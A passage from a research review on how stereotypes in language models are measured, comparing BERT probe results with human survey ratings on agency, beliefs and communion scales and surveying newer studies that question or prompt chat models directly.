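Even so, the difficulties with agency and competence recur across these studies, which complicates the comparison with the survey. Raters agree more about a group's agency than about its communion, but the coding of words and texts is often less reliable for agency. The survey is therefore the weaker measure on the communion scales, and the coded words are the weaker measure on power, dominance and confidence. Status may be the best compromise, because raters agree about it fairly well and Fraser and colleagues recovered it accurately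 from several sources of free text. But the scales for status and wealth never reached the mark of 5 in An and colleagues' comparisons, so the probe provided little data where the test would have been most reliable.

### Coding by language model

A language model could in principle read words in context and code thousands of them quickly. Ayesh and colleagues tested six models on their sentences, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. None chose the exact score on the seven-point scale more than half the time. With only three options (low, neutral and high), GPT-4o reached 86% for trust, but the best result for competence was 74%, from a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on their own data.

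Newer models don't necessarily solve the problem. Muthukumarana and colleagues gave GPT Astra-6 the same 50 pairs of stories and the same criteria as their human readers. They measured its agreement with the readers' median scores using weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts near misses as partial agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.184 to 0.359 across the four qualities, which is low given how well the readers agreed with one another.

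Even with better agreement, a model used as a coder may have learned the same stereotypes as the model under test. It would then be prone to code "violent" as poor for the same reason a biased human coder might. Researchers would still need people to check its codes, preferably people who had no part in designing the probe.

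## Where do the coded words and the survey agree, and where do they disagree?

An and colleagues used their coded words to rank white-associated female names against Black-associated female names and, separately, against white-associated male names. Each comparison produced 15 orderings, one for every scale except "conservative – liberal", which no words fit.

The researchers then checked which group ranked higher in the survey, which used slightly different groups. Cao and colleagues asked about Black and white people without mentioning gender, and about women and men without mentioning race, so nobody rated Black women or white men. An and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch.

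The survey figures also come from only some of the raters. The race comparison uses white and Black raters separately. The gender comparison has columns for "male" and "female" annotators, but the figures come only from white men and white women, which leaves out Black raters' answers about women and men. Neither comparison has a column for Hispanic raters, who were about a quarter of the participants.

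An and colleagues could have made more comparisons, because the probe also included names associated with Black men and with Asian and Hispanic women and men, and the survey covers Asian and Hispanic people. They didn't compare the results for any of these names with the survey, so the evidence consists of 30 orderings from three sets of names.

### Black-associated and white-associated female names

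The table shows whether Black-associated names ranked higher or lower than white-associated names on each scale. "Higher" means closer to the second adjective, and "5+" marks a difference of at least five votes. The last two columns give the survey average for Black people minus the average for white people.

| Trait scale | Black-associated names in the probe | White raters | Black raters |
|---|---|---|---|
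| powerless – powerful | higher (5+) | −43.6 | −17.2 |
| low status – high status | lower | −53.1 | −25.0 |
| dominated – dominant | higher (5+) | −46.3 | −17.2 |
| poor – wealthy | lower | −47.8 | −36.2 |
| unconfident – confident | lower (5+) | −22.7 | +6.2 |
| unassertive – competitive | lower | −29.4 | −4.2 |
| traditional – modern | lower (5+) | −29.1 | −26.6 |
| religious – science-oriented | lower | −25.8 | −60.1 |
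| conventional – alternative | higher | −2.9 | +5.4 |
| conservative – liberal | no words | +13.8 | −3.8 |
| untrustworthy – trustworthy | lower | −28.3 | −15.9 |
| dishonest – sincere | lower | −19.2 | −19.6 |
| cold – warm | lower (5+) | −3.8 | +7.6 |
| threatening – benevolent | lower (5+) | −22.8 | +14.2 |
| repellent – likable | lower (5+) | −18.8 | +12.8 |
| egoistic – altruistic | lower (5+) | −3.1 | −20.2 |

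The probe matches white raters on 12 of the 15 scales and Black raters on nine. White raters placed Black people lower on all 15, so they disagree with the probe only on the three scales where Black-associated names ranked higher: power, dominance and alternativeness. Black raters also disagree with the probe on power and dominance, and on confidence, warmth, benevolence and likability.

The mismatch with white raters on alternativeness means little, because their overall ratings of Black and white people differ by only 2.9 points, and white men and women disagreed. White men rated white people as more alternative by 22.3 points, while white women rated Black people as more alternative by 7.9. If the comparison had used only white women, the probe would have matched on alternativeness but not on warmth, leaving the total at 12 scales.

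An and colleagues report that the probe agrees with the survey particularly where the human results are strongest, meaning that the survey averages differ by at least 20 points. On race, this holds for Black raters, whose ratings the probe matches on all five scales with a gap that large and on only four of the other ten. It doesn't hold for white raters, whose ratings the probe matches at the same rate in both cases, on eight of the ten scales with a large gap and four of the other five.

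Adding the gender comparison makes the pattern clearer. Across all four sets of raters, the probe matches 24 of 27 large gaps and 17 of 33 smaller ones. These totals overstate the evidence because they count each of the probe's orderings twice, against two sets of raters. But a working probe should match large gaps more often, because small gaps are the most likely to reverse with a new panel.

The size of the probe's differences is a much poorer guide to whether it agrees with the survey. The probe matches Black raters on all seven scales where the vote difference was below 5, but on only two of the eight where it was 5 or more, modernity and altruism. There is no such pattern for White raters, whom the probe matches on six of the same seven scales and six of the same eight.

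One possible reason is that a few similar words, such as "brutal" and "cruel", produced several of the large differences. If coders placed these words on the four communion scales that showed a large difference, and also at the powerful and dominant ends of two agency scales, then the same words account for four matches with white raters and the probe's two most serious mismatches.

### Why power and dominance disagree

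Both sets of raters placed Black people at least 17 points below white people on power and dominance, but Black-associated names ranked higher on each. This disagreement could come from how the coders treated violent words, a real difference between stereotypes of Black women and of Black people in general, or something about the names.

Judging from the printed word lists, the coding of violent words is a likely cause of the disagreement. Coding "ruthless" or "brutal" as powerful would raise the power scores of Black-associated names. The difference could widen if a coder placed "sweet" and "soft", which were linked to white-associated female names, at the powerless or dominated end. An and Rudinger give a similar example, in which BERT links "Nichelle" to "violent" and "Nancy" to "quiet".

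Coding would also explain why the agency scales gave different results. Human ratings of power, status and wealth tend to rise and fall together, but in the probe, Black-associated names ranked higher on power and dominance and lower on status, wealth, confidence and competitiveness. Violence suggests force but not money or prestige, while "educated", "sophisticated" and "confident", all linked to white-associated names, suggest standing and self-assurance.

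The survey raters did not always associate threat with power. White raters placed both Black people (31.4) and men (39.7) towards the threatening end of the scale, but they rated Black people as fairly powerless (37.1) and men as very powerful (81.4). Coding violent words as powerful would therefore tend to match the survey for men and contradict it for Black people.

The results fit that pattern. BERT also linked several of these words, including "ruthless" and "brutal", to white-associated male names more than to female ones. Male names ranked higher on power and dominance, as men did in the survey. If the coding of violent words caused the mismatch for race, it probably helped cause the match for gender too, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the mismatch as a coding problem while counting the match as a success.

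Anyone with the coders' votes could settle much of this by removing the violent words and recounting. The description of An and colleagues' public code repository mentions a demonstration of the distractor generator and code for evaluating the results, but no record of how each coder assigned each word.

**Stereotypes of Black women.** An and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that stereotypes of Black women differ from those of Black people in general. There is good evidence that the survey's categories are a poor guide to stereotypes of women. A 2013 study by Ghavami and Peplau, summarised in W. W. Norton's textbook section *2.2 Sexism and Stereotypes*, asked people to describe ethnic groups with and without a stated gender. When no gender was given, the descriptions were closer to those of the group's men than its women. Of the 15 most common stereotypes of Black people, 12 were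 shared with Black men but only five with Black women.

In the survey, white raters also scored white people more like men than like women. Their average power rating was 80.7 for white people, 81.4 for men and 46.8 for women. Across the six agency scales, their averages for white people differed from those for men by about 5 points and from those for women by about 29. These raters may have been thinking mainly of men when they judged "white people", whereas the probe used names such as Emily and Nancy.

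A rough adjustment is to compare Black people with women rather than with white people, assuming that raters mostly picture white women when they read "women." Among white raters, the gap in power then shrinks from 43.6 points to 9.7, and the gap in dominance from 46.3 to 8.0. Among Black raters, the dominance gap falls to 0.7. White raters' gaps in status and wealth remain larger, at 19.4 and 26.4. The comparison is still flawed because raters may mostly picture Black men when they read "Black people." But it shows that the survey is much weaker evidence about Black and white women's power than the original gap suggests.

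Even if the benchmark is poor, the probe would be right only if people saw Black women as more powerful and dominant than white women, and the stereotypes described in the literature don't clearly support this. Cao and colleagues expect the "welfare queen" stereotype of Black women to appear as low agency. They also cite Ghavami and Peplau's finding that people describe Black women as having an attitude, and interpret this as low communion.

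*Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of AI companions with racial identities, likewise reports in its literature review that people stereotype Black women as hostile. This matches the words the probe found. But hostility fits best under communion, and it affects power only if a coder decides that hostile people are powerful. The review also describes aggression as a stereotype of Black people in general, so the violent words don't need an explanation specific to women.

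**The word "dominant" in another model.** Some support for a distinct stereotype seems to come from the emergent associations that Cao and colleagues found in RoBERTa. "Dominant" was among the 50 strongest for Black women. But it also appeared for three other groups of women:

| Group | Higher score of the two parts | Increase for the combination | Score of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native American women | 0.068 | 0.086 | 0.154 |
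| Latinas | 0.072 | 0.081 | 0.153 |
| Indian women | 0.047 | 0.081 | 0.128 |
| Black women | 0.047 | 0.079 | 0.126 |

Black women have the smallest increase and the lowest total of the four, so the result isn't specific to them. The result also conflicts with human stereotypes of at least two of the other groups. According to *Stereotypically Yours*, people stereotype Latina women as subservient to their partners and families, and Indigenous women as submissive to men. A model that had learned those stereotypes should not link either group to "dominant".

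The scores are also for single adjectives, so a high score for "dominant" doesn't by itself show where a group falls on the full scale. "Dominated", the opposite of "dominant", is also among the 50 strongest emergent associations for Indian women. Adding the increases to the published scores gives 0.128 for "dominant" and 0.114 for "dominated", so Indian women lean only slightly towards the dominant end. RoBERTa may link some combinations of race or nationality and female gender to dominance in general, without representing the women as dominant. The published list has no "dominated" score for Black women, so their position on the scale can't be worked out from it.

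"Powerful" does not appear among the 50 associations for any group. The list also comes from RoBERTa, while the probe tested BERT. The list is therefore very weak evidence that BERT has learned a stereotype of Black women as powerful and dominant.

Black-associated names also differ from white-associated ones in social class, frequency and number of tokens. The class difference should lower status and wealth, as the probe found, but there is no obvious reason for it to raise power or dominance. Rarity and token count could change which answers BERT picks, but nothing suggests they would favour powerful-sounding words in particular.

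How clearly a name signals gender might matter more. An and colleagues changed all gendered pronouns in the questions to "they", which left the name as the main clue to gender. In the single-question results, "man" was linked more strongly to Black-associated female names than to white-associated female names (relative difference 0.033, p < 0.0001). The probe's clustering also barely separated Black-associated female names from male ones. BERT may have recognised Tanisha as a woman's name less reliably than Emily.

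If so, part of the apparent racial difference could be a gender difference. Black-associated female names ranked higher on three scales (power, dominance and alternativeness), and white-associated male names also ranked above female names on all three. An and Rudinger also found that gender affected BERT's behaviour in most comparisons when they held race and token count fixed. Across all 15 scales, however, Black-associated female names differed from white-associated female names in the same direction as male names did on only eight, about what chance would produce. Unclear gender might contribute to the two mismatches, but it can't explain the results as a whole.

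Coding is the best explanation of the three because it accounts for the direction of the mismatch and the split between power and status. Separately, the survey and the probe cover different groups, so the survey cannot show whether the probe's ordering is wrong. Researchers could investigate further by surveying people about Black women and white women directly, and by running the same comparison with Black-associated and white-associated male names. If the Black-associated male names also ranked higher on power and dominance, a stereotype specific to Black women would be an unlikely cause.

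### White-associated female and male names

The gender comparison has the same format. The last two columns give the survey average for women minus the average for men.

| Trait scale | Female names in the probe | White men as raters | White women as raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| powerless – powerful | lower (5+) | −42.5 | −34.7 |
| low status – high status | lower | −33.0 | −30.4 |
| dominated – dominant | lower (5+) | −41.3 | −53.0 |
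| poor – wealthy | higher | −23.5 | −8.4 |
| unconfident – confident | lower | −20.0 | −24.2 |
| unassertive – competitive | lower | −22.3 | −14.9 |
| traditional – modern | lower | +0.2 | +14.9 |
| religious – science-oriented | higher | −16.5 | +8.8 |
| conventional – alternative | lower | −4.0 | +17.6 |
| conservative – liberal | no words | +17.3 | +17.8 |
| untrustworthy – trustworthy | lower | +3.8 | −3.6 |
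| dishonest – sincere | higher (5+) | +5.5 | +4.9 |
| cold – warm | lower | +7.0 | +12.6 |
| threatening – benevolent | higher | +22.5 | +20.1 |
| repellent – likable | lower | −6.8 | +5.7 |
| egoistic – altruistic | higher | +6.7 | +9.2 |

The published table marks the three large probe differences with the wrong symbol, the one for a 20-point survey gap. This report marks them "5+" on the assumption that An and colleagues meant the symbol for five votes.

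The probe matches white men's ratings on ten of the 15 scales, white women's on ten, and both groups' on eight, including five of the six agency scales. Agency is its clearest success, because the survey gaps on power, status, dominance and confidence are all at least 20 points for both groups. The probe also matches both groups on benevolence, the only communion scale with gaps that large.

White men and white women order the groups differently on four scales. The probe matches the women's order on science orientation and trustworthiness and the men's on alternativeness and likability, so the equal totals are partly a coincidence. Combining all white raters instead of splitting them by gender would reduce the number of matches to nine.

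On the remaining three scales, the probe ranks female names as wealthier, less modern and colder than male names, which contradicts both sets of raters. Each difference was less than 5 votes, so two words that all three coders assigned to the same scale could reverse it.

**Modernity** is the weakest of these mismatches. White men's ratings averaged 59.5 for women and 59.3 for men. The average for women appears to come from only two raters, so the order would have reversed if either had set the slider one point lower. White women rated women as clearly more modern than men. But Black raters, whom An and colleagues left out of the gender comparison, averaged 64.8 for women and 67.0 for men, which agrees with the probe. This is also weak evidence, because the figure for men almost certainly comes from a single person.

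The disagreement over **wealth** is harder to dismiss, because white men, white women and Black raters all ranked men as wealthier, although the gap ranged from 8.4 to 32 points. The printed word lists do little to explain why female names ranked higher in the coded words. In the results pooled over 50 questions, "college" and "leader" were linked to female names, and a coder might associate either with money. But the survey comparison used separate results from 12 questions, and the published lists don't show which words from those questions received votes for wealth.

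**Warmth** is the most surprising mismatch, because every set of raters saw women as warmer and the clearest question linked "caring", "sweet", "generous" and "helpful" to female names. If that question was among the 12, words from the other questions must have outweighed its words. One may be "friendly", which was linked to male names in the pooled results (relative difference 0.024, p < 0.0001).

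The coders may also have spread the kind words across several scales. Cao and colleagues' list of near-synonyms, for instance, put "generous" under benevolent, "helpful" under altruistic, and "friendly", "kind" and "loving" under warm. "Loving" was linked to female names in the clearest question, but with a p-value of 0.13, so it would not have qualified for coding. There is no sign that An and colleagues used this list, but a similar division of the words would produce much the same result. Female names did rank higher on benevolence, altruism and sincerity, and lower on warmth, trustworthiness and likability.

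A single average for communion might therefore have agreed with the survey better than the six separate scales. At least an arbitrary choice between "warm" and "benevolent" could not have turned a plausible finding into a mismatch. But there would also have been fewer orderings, and three of the communion matches would not have counted separately.

### Whose view the probe should match

White and Black raters ordered Black and white people differently on five of the 15 scales that the probe covers:

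| Trait scale | Higher according to white raters | Higher according to Black raters | Probe agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|
| unconfident – confident | white people | Black people | white raters |
| conventional – alternative | white people | Black people | Black raters |
| cold – warm | white people | Black people | white raters |
| threatening – benevolent | white people | Black people | white raters |
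| repellent – likable | white people | Black people | white raters |

These five scales account for the difference between 12 matches and nine. The two sets of raters agree on the other ten. The probe matches both sets on eight of those and neither on the remaining two, power and dominance.

An and colleagues conclude that the probe's results are more consistent with white raters' views. The totals support this, but a four-to-one split on five scales could easily arise by chance. Both sets of raters show a gap of at least 10 points on only two of the five scales, benevolence and likability. Violent words may have determined the probe's ordering on both, in which case those two scales are not independent evidence. The small number of Black raters adds uncertainty.

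Agreement between the survey and RoBERTa is also mixed. When Cao and colleagues' sensitivity test ranked the sixteen traits for each group, the ranking agreed slightly better with raters from that group. For Black people, Kendall's tau was 0.47 with Black raters and 0.37 with white raters. For white people, it was 0.08 with white raters and −0.13 with Black raters. These results don't contradict the probe's, because the test ranks traits within one group and uses a different model.

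Averaging all raters would not avoid the choice, because about 55% of the participants were white and 15% were Black, so white raters would have influenced the result most. That might be appropriate for estimating the most common view in the country, but it would be less appropriate for estimating the view in BERT's training text, whose writers are not a representative sample of Americans.

The right choice depends on the purpose of the test. To check whether the probe measures the model's associations correctly, researchers would ideally compare its results with the stereotypes in the model's training text, which neither panel measured. To check whether the model might cause harm, they need to know whether it has learned a damaging stereotype, even if only some people recognise it. If BERT links Black-associated names to threat, that matters whether or not Black raters believe American society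 makes the same association.

The fairest way to validate a probe is to leave out the scales on which the raters disagree. The probe then matches the survey on 8 of 10 scales for race and 8 of 11 for gender. A stricter rule would keep only the scales on which both sets of raters show a gap of at least 20 points in the same direction. Four scales for race and five for gender meet that standard, and the probe matches the survey on all nine.

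That perfect score depends on the threshold. The two clearest mismatches, power and dominance, both had gaps of 17.2 points among Black raters. Lowering the threshold to 15 therefore adds them back, along with two more matches, and the score becomes 11 out of 13.

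## What happens when chat models are asked directly or made to write?

Researchers had to infer BERT's and RoBERTa's associations from probabilities and mistakes. They can ask a chat model the same questions that Cao and colleagues asked their raters. They can also have it write about a group and then look for traits in the text.

Jeoung, Ge and Diesner (2023) developed StereoMap, an early version of the direct approach. They took their questions from the stereotype content model, as most later studies have done. That model has no equivalent of the beliefs dimension, so studies based on it can show whether chat models reproduce human stereotypes in general, but not whether they do so on scales such as "conservative – liberal".

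### The same questions for people and models

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, used the warmth and competence dimensions to study seven groups: women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people. The classic surveys had covered only women, men and gay men, so they recruited 97 new participants. They gave these people and three models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2) three tasks:

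- Rating: score from 1 to 5 how well a word such as "sincere" or "capable" describes a group, as society sees it.
- Selection: choose the one word from a list that describes the group best.
- Elicitation: describe the group in freely chosen keywords.

People, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gave similar answers in the rating task. Women scored highest on warmth and men on competence, while gay men, lesbians and bisexual people were close together in the middle. Gemini differed most, and tended to rate a group high on one dimension and low on the other. Ostrow and Lopez describe the rank correlation between models and people as strong for competence and moderate for warmth. With only seven groups, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the warmth result is weak evidence that the models and people agree.

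The models also gave higher ratings overall. People's averages ran from about 2 to 4, while the models' ran from about 3 to 4. A test that compares only rankings would miss this difference.

The freely chosen keywords matched less well than the ratings. People's most common words for nonbinary people were "confused", "weird", "brave", "lost" and "weak", while GPT-3.5's were "inclusive", "diverse", "empathetic", "courageous" and "progressive". Several of GPT-3.5's words, such as "traditional" and "conservative" for men and heterosexual people, belong to the ABC model's beliefs dimension, which the study didn't measure.

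### Tests without a human survey

Di, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They also used warmth and competence, and had each of six models rate the residents of China's 34 provincial-level regions on four traits for each dimension.

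In all six models, regions with higher competence ratings tended to have lower warmth ratings. The correlation ranged from −0.56 in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to −0.16 in GPT-5.4, and was statistically significant in every model except GPT-5.4. The stereotype content model predicts mixed stereotypes of this kind. But a model could show this trade-off and still rank the regions differently than people do, and Di and colleagues didn't survey people to check.

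Across the 31 mainland regions, competence ratings had an average correlation of 0.81 with economic output, and warmth ratings had one of −0.33. The competence result fits the theory's claim that high status makes a group seem competent. These correlations don't show that Chinese people hold the same views of each region.

Wu, Li and Xue, in *SCoUT* (2026), also used warmth and competence, but had models compare 98 groups two at a time. The model had to say which of the two was warmer, or which was more competent. The researchers then gave each group a position, u, and an uncertainty, σ, chosen to fit the answers as well as possible:

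P(model picks group i over group j) = Φ[ (uᵢ − uⱼ) ÷ √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) ]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If two groups have the same position, the probability is 50%. If their positions differ by 1 and each has an uncertainty of 0.5, the model should pick the higher group about 92% of the time. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the fitted positions correctly predicted about 95% of its choices on pairs left out of the fitting.

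Comparisons have an advantage over ratings for a test based on orderings. When Wu and colleagues had groups rated one at a time, more than a third received the same warmth score, so those groups could not be ordered. But a forced choice can produce an ordering even if the model barely distinguishes the groups. Wu and colleagues, like Di and colleagues, collected no new human ratings.

Both studies found that models agree with one another more about competence than about warmth. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for competence and 0.76 for warmth in Di and colleagues' ratings, and 0.97 and 0.92 in Wu and colleagues' comparisons. Wu and colleagues suggest that models agree more about competence because text links groups to status more consistently than to the circumstances that make them seem warm or cold. Human raters also agree more about agency than about communion, though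 perhaps for a different reason.

### Matching each group but not the difference between them

In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) studied attitudes to Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that young people in multicultural cities use. In the rating task, 83 Dutch speakers and seven models rated Straattaal and Standard Dutch on the same six sliders, from 0 to 100, for speakers' age, gender, social class, migration background and region, and for how positively the respondent viewed the variety. The study used neither the ABC model nor warmth and competence.

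The models' ratings of the two varieties correlated with people's ratings at between 0.37 (Gemma 3 27B) and 0.94 (GPT-5.1). When the researchers subtracted one variety's ratings from the other's, the correlations ranged from −0.54 to 0.71. A model can therefore match people's descriptions of each group fairly well and still get the ordering wrong. However, each correlation in the second set is based on only six differences, so even 0.71 could arise by chance.

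The models' views were closest to people's on who speaks Straattaal. People rated its speakers 45 points more likely to have a migration background than speakers of Standard Dutch, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 both gave a difference of about 50. The models were much less negative than people about the variety itself. People rated Straattaal 44 points less favourably than Standard Dutch, compared with 10 points for GPT-5.1 and 6 for Claude.

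Part of that gap comes from the prompts. A third of them told the model to answer as a Straattaal speaker, which made it prefer Straattaal. Based on the published averages, the seven models would have rated Straattaal roughly 25 points lower without that instruction, which is still well short of the human figure.

### Refusals

Chat models sometimes refuse to answer questions about stereotypes. In pilot tests, Gemini refused about a third of the prompts, so Ostrow and Lopez turned off its safety settings. Llama 2 refused the selection task so often that they left the model out of that task's results.

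Refusals can bias a comparison because they mostly affect negative words. The human participants could select "cold" as well as "warm", but the models generally refused to choose negative words, so Ostrow and Lopez removed those words from the models' list. When a model has only favourable options, its answers can't show that it links a group to coldness. This matters especially for the ABC scales, because most of them have an unflattering end. In Ostrow and Lopez's prompts, the type of question affected refusals more than the group being asked about did, so rewording the questions may recover some of the missing answers.

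### Knowing a stereotype and applying it

Direct questions are usually about how society views a group, as in Cao and colleagues' survey. But a model can describe a stereotype that has no effect on its other answers, just as people can describe stereotypes they reject. To find out whether a model applies a stereotype, researchers need to give it a task without asking for the stereotype.

Di and colleagues described two candidates who differed only in their home region and had the models choose one for a university place, a job, a friendship or a similar opportunity. They tested every pair of regions in both orders. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region won all its comparisons and another won none. For work, the models tended to choose candidates from regions with larger economies, with an average correlation of 0.76.

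These results show that a region's name can change a decision, but the effect would probably be smaller in practice. The candidates were otherwise identical and the model had to pick one, so even a slight preference could decide every comparison. Real applicants differ in many ways, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant effect when they changed only the names on fuller applications.

Wu and colleagues found the parts of a Llama model whose activity best predicted its judgments of groups' warmth, then strengthened or weakened that activity while the model wrote reviews of professors. Strengthening it raised the average score on a measure of communal language from 58 to 87, and weakening it lowered the score to 40. The parts involved in judging warmth therefore also affect the model's writing, although this doesn't show that the model uses them to stereotype professors when their activity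 is left unchanged.

Indirect questions also have problems. Oldenhof and colleagues also gave each model a list of words and two names, one typical of people with a migration background and one typical of people without, and asked it to assign each word to one of the names. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is fully stereotypical, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and Qwen3 30B scored 0.05. Researchers have treated this test as a measure of implicit attitudes, which in people are automatic associations.

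Forty people who did the same task averaged 0.84. In 100 of 160 rounds, they gave every Straattaal word to the name associated with migration and every standard word to the other name. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that many had noticed the pattern and were deliberately following a rule. A high score from a model could have the same explanation, so an indirect question may not reveal an association that a direct one would miss.

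### Choosing a theme for a story

The 2025 study by Cao and colleagues, which drew on their four-language survey, is the only one in this section that uses the ABC scales. To score GPT-3.5 on those scales, the researchers told it that it was a writer working on a piece about a group, such as immigrants, and had it choose one of two traits as the theme, or "neither". They paired positive traits with positive ones and negative with negative, so the model couldn't simply choose a positive trait over a negative one.

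They repeated each choice ten times and averaged each trait's results over all its pairings. GPT-3.5 only had to name the theme, so the scores show which traits it tended to choose for a story, not how it would have portrayed the group.

The researchers wanted to know whether stereotypes from one country affect a model's answers in another country's language, which they call stereotype leakage. They used a regression, a method for estimating how well several measurements together predict another:

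M = α₁H(English) + α₂H(Russian) + α₃H(Chinese) + α₄H(Hindi) + βL + C

M is the model's score in one language, for example Chinese. Each H is the human score from one of the four surveys. L is the score from a BERT model trained only on the language being tested, and C is a constant. Each set of scores has 960 values, one for each pairing of the 32 adjectives with the 30 groups. If α₁ is positive, GPT-3.5's Chinese scores tend to be higher where American ratings are higher, even after the regression accounts for the Chinese ratings and the Chinese BERT model's scores. The researchers counted this as leakage if the p-value was below 0.05.

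They also tested two older multilingual models, scoring mBERT with SeT and mT5 with ILPS. The table shows the coefficients they report in the text.

| Model | Source of the human ratings | Language of the model's answers | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | English | Chinese | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | English | Hindi | 0.02 |
| mBERT | Hindi | Chinese | 0.06 |
| mBERT | Hindi | English | 0.02 |
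| mBERT | English | Hindi | 0.02 |
| mT5 | Chinese | Hindi | 0.06 |
| mT5 | Russian | Hindi | 0.02 |

GPT-3.5 had seven significant leakages, and the two in the table were the largest. English ratings predicted its answers in all three other languages, while Russian and Hindi ratings predicted its answers in English. Cao and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 had the most leakage of the three models. It had the largest number of significant results, but they warn that coefficients can't be compared across models because the models' score ranges differ. The leakage in GPT-3.5 may therefore be more widespread without being stronger.

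Noise in the survey is another reason for caution, since some averages came from only five people. Suppose that Americans and Indians share a stereotype and GPT-3.5 learned it from Hindi text. If the small Hindi panel measured that stereotype poorly, the American ratings could help predict the model's Hindi answers, which would look like leakage from English in the regression. The researchers also acknowledge that they couldn't test the cause directly by retraining GPT-3.5 without one of the languages.

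The examples are most convincing when the model's answers contradict the local survey. Chinese raters viewed immigrants favourably, but GPT-3.5's Chinese answers linked immigrants to "threatening", "repellent" and "dishonest", in line with Russian and American stereotypes. VDV soldiers, a Russian unit that no English-language rater knew, are a weaker example. GPT-3.5's English answers linked them to "confident", "competitive" and "threatening", but it could have learned this from English text about the Russian army, or from the word "soldier" alone.

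GPT-3.5 also failed to follow the instructions more often for some groups than others. In Chinese, 108 of its 2,880 answers about feminists didn't match any of the options, compared with 20 for women. In Russian, it sometimes changed "poor" to "wealthy" for migrant workers and, for Texans, answered "cowboy", which wasn't an option.

### Lists of fifty characteristics

In *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2025) asked ChatGPT 4.5, ChatGPT 3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral to list the characteristics of 87 social categories in their own words, then sorted the answers into 14 dimensions. These include sociability and morality (components of warmth), ability and assertiveness (components of competence), status, beliefs, health and appearance. People's descriptions of groups fall into the same 14 dimensions, but the models mention some of them more or less often than people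 do. The models' answers to these direct questions also helped predict what they wrote in stories about the same groups.

An earlier version, *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024), covers the three older models and compares them in detail with human data. Each model listed 50 words that most Americans would use to describe a group. The table shows how well three properties of these lists correlated with the same properties of people's descriptions.

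| Property | ChatGPT 3.5 | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often each dimension comes up | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.935 |
| Which end of the dimension the words favour | 0.555 | 0.600 | 0.601 |
| How positive the words are | 0.230 | 0.267 | 0.108 |

The models' descriptions covered the same subjects as people's but often differed in content. On a scale from −1 (immoral) to 1 (moral), people's descriptions averaged −0.09, ChatGPT's 0.30 and Mixtral's 0.45. Llama 3 was closest to people at −0.14. It was also the only one of the three without extra training as a chatbot, which supports Nicolas and Caliskan's suggestion that this training makes models more positive. But they can't rule out other causes with only one such model, which also came from a different company.

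These correlations average over all the groups, so they can't show whether a model ranks the groups as people do. In a separate analysis that comes closer to testing this, the positivity of ChatGPT's lists explained 55% of the variation in how favourably people rated the groups. ChatGPT was more positive than people overall, but it still tended to describe unpopular groups less favourably than popular ones, much as the models in Ostrow and Lopez's study did.

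Beliefs accounted for 7% to 10% of the models' words in these lists and 7% of people's, so a test limited to warmth and competence misses a regular part of the stereotypes. The ABC scales cover beliefs but not ability, which 17% to 21% of the words concerned. Only 7.8% of ChatGPT's first answers were about sociability, compared with 17.5% of its fiftieth answers, so asking for five words would produce a smaller share about communion than asking for fifty.

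### Associations in open-ended stories

*StereoTales* uses a method closer to ordinary writing and doesn't rely on either psychological model. The study gave 23 models one fact about a character, such as a religion or an income level, and a situation, such as a job interview. Each model wrote a story of about 200 words and filled in the other details. Three language models then extracted the character's age, job, education and other attributes from each of about 650,000 stories.

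The researchers measured how strongly one attribute, a, leads to another, b, by calculating the lift:

lift(a, b) = P(b given a) ÷ P(b)

If, for example, 10% of all characters worked in finance but 25% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 2.5. The researchers kept the 1,580 associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2.

Giskard (2026), the company behind the study, had 247 people in the United Kingdom score, from 1 to 5, whether the associations reinforced harmful stereotypes. The median score was 4 or more for 118 associations, and every model produced at least 20 of these. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters to finance, and all 23 linked nonbinary characters to the arts. Larger and more capable models did no better.

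The same 23 models also judged the associations, and their average scores had a rank correlation of 0.62 with people's. Compared with people, the models underestimated the harm of stereotypes about income, education, religion, political views and several other attributes, and slightly overestimated it for gender. The differences were small, at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. But a model checking its own stories would be least reliable on some of the attributes that appeared most often in the harmful associations, including income and education, because the models underestimated the harm of those stereotypes.

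Participants in this comparison judged whether an association was harmful, while those in the ABC surveys judged how society sees a group. Agreement shows that models flag many of the same harms as people do, but it doesn't validate the associations as measures of human stereotypes. About 90% of the participants were white, and people from other backgrounds might have judged some associations differently.

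In the stories, about half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages tested. This suggests that models mostly pick up local stereotypes, whereas Cao and colleagues emphasise stereotypes that cross between languages. The two findings are compatible if a minority of associations are shared. Similarly, *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) examined internal features of three models and classified only 6% to 18% of them as independent of language.

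A model's answers in a language may still be far from the views of that language's speakers. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) measured how much more emotional models consider women than men, and compared this gap with the one found in each country's personality surveys. In Korean, Claude's gap was 2.04 standard deviations, five times the 0.41 found in Korean surveys and twice the 0.98 found in American ones. However, the surveys record how women and men describe themselves, and people's stereotypes may also exaggerate that difference.

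### What carries over from BERT and RoBERTa

The table shows what each study can contribute to a comparison with the older results.

| Study | Framework | Newest models tested | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | ABC | GPT-3.5 | Ratings of groups |
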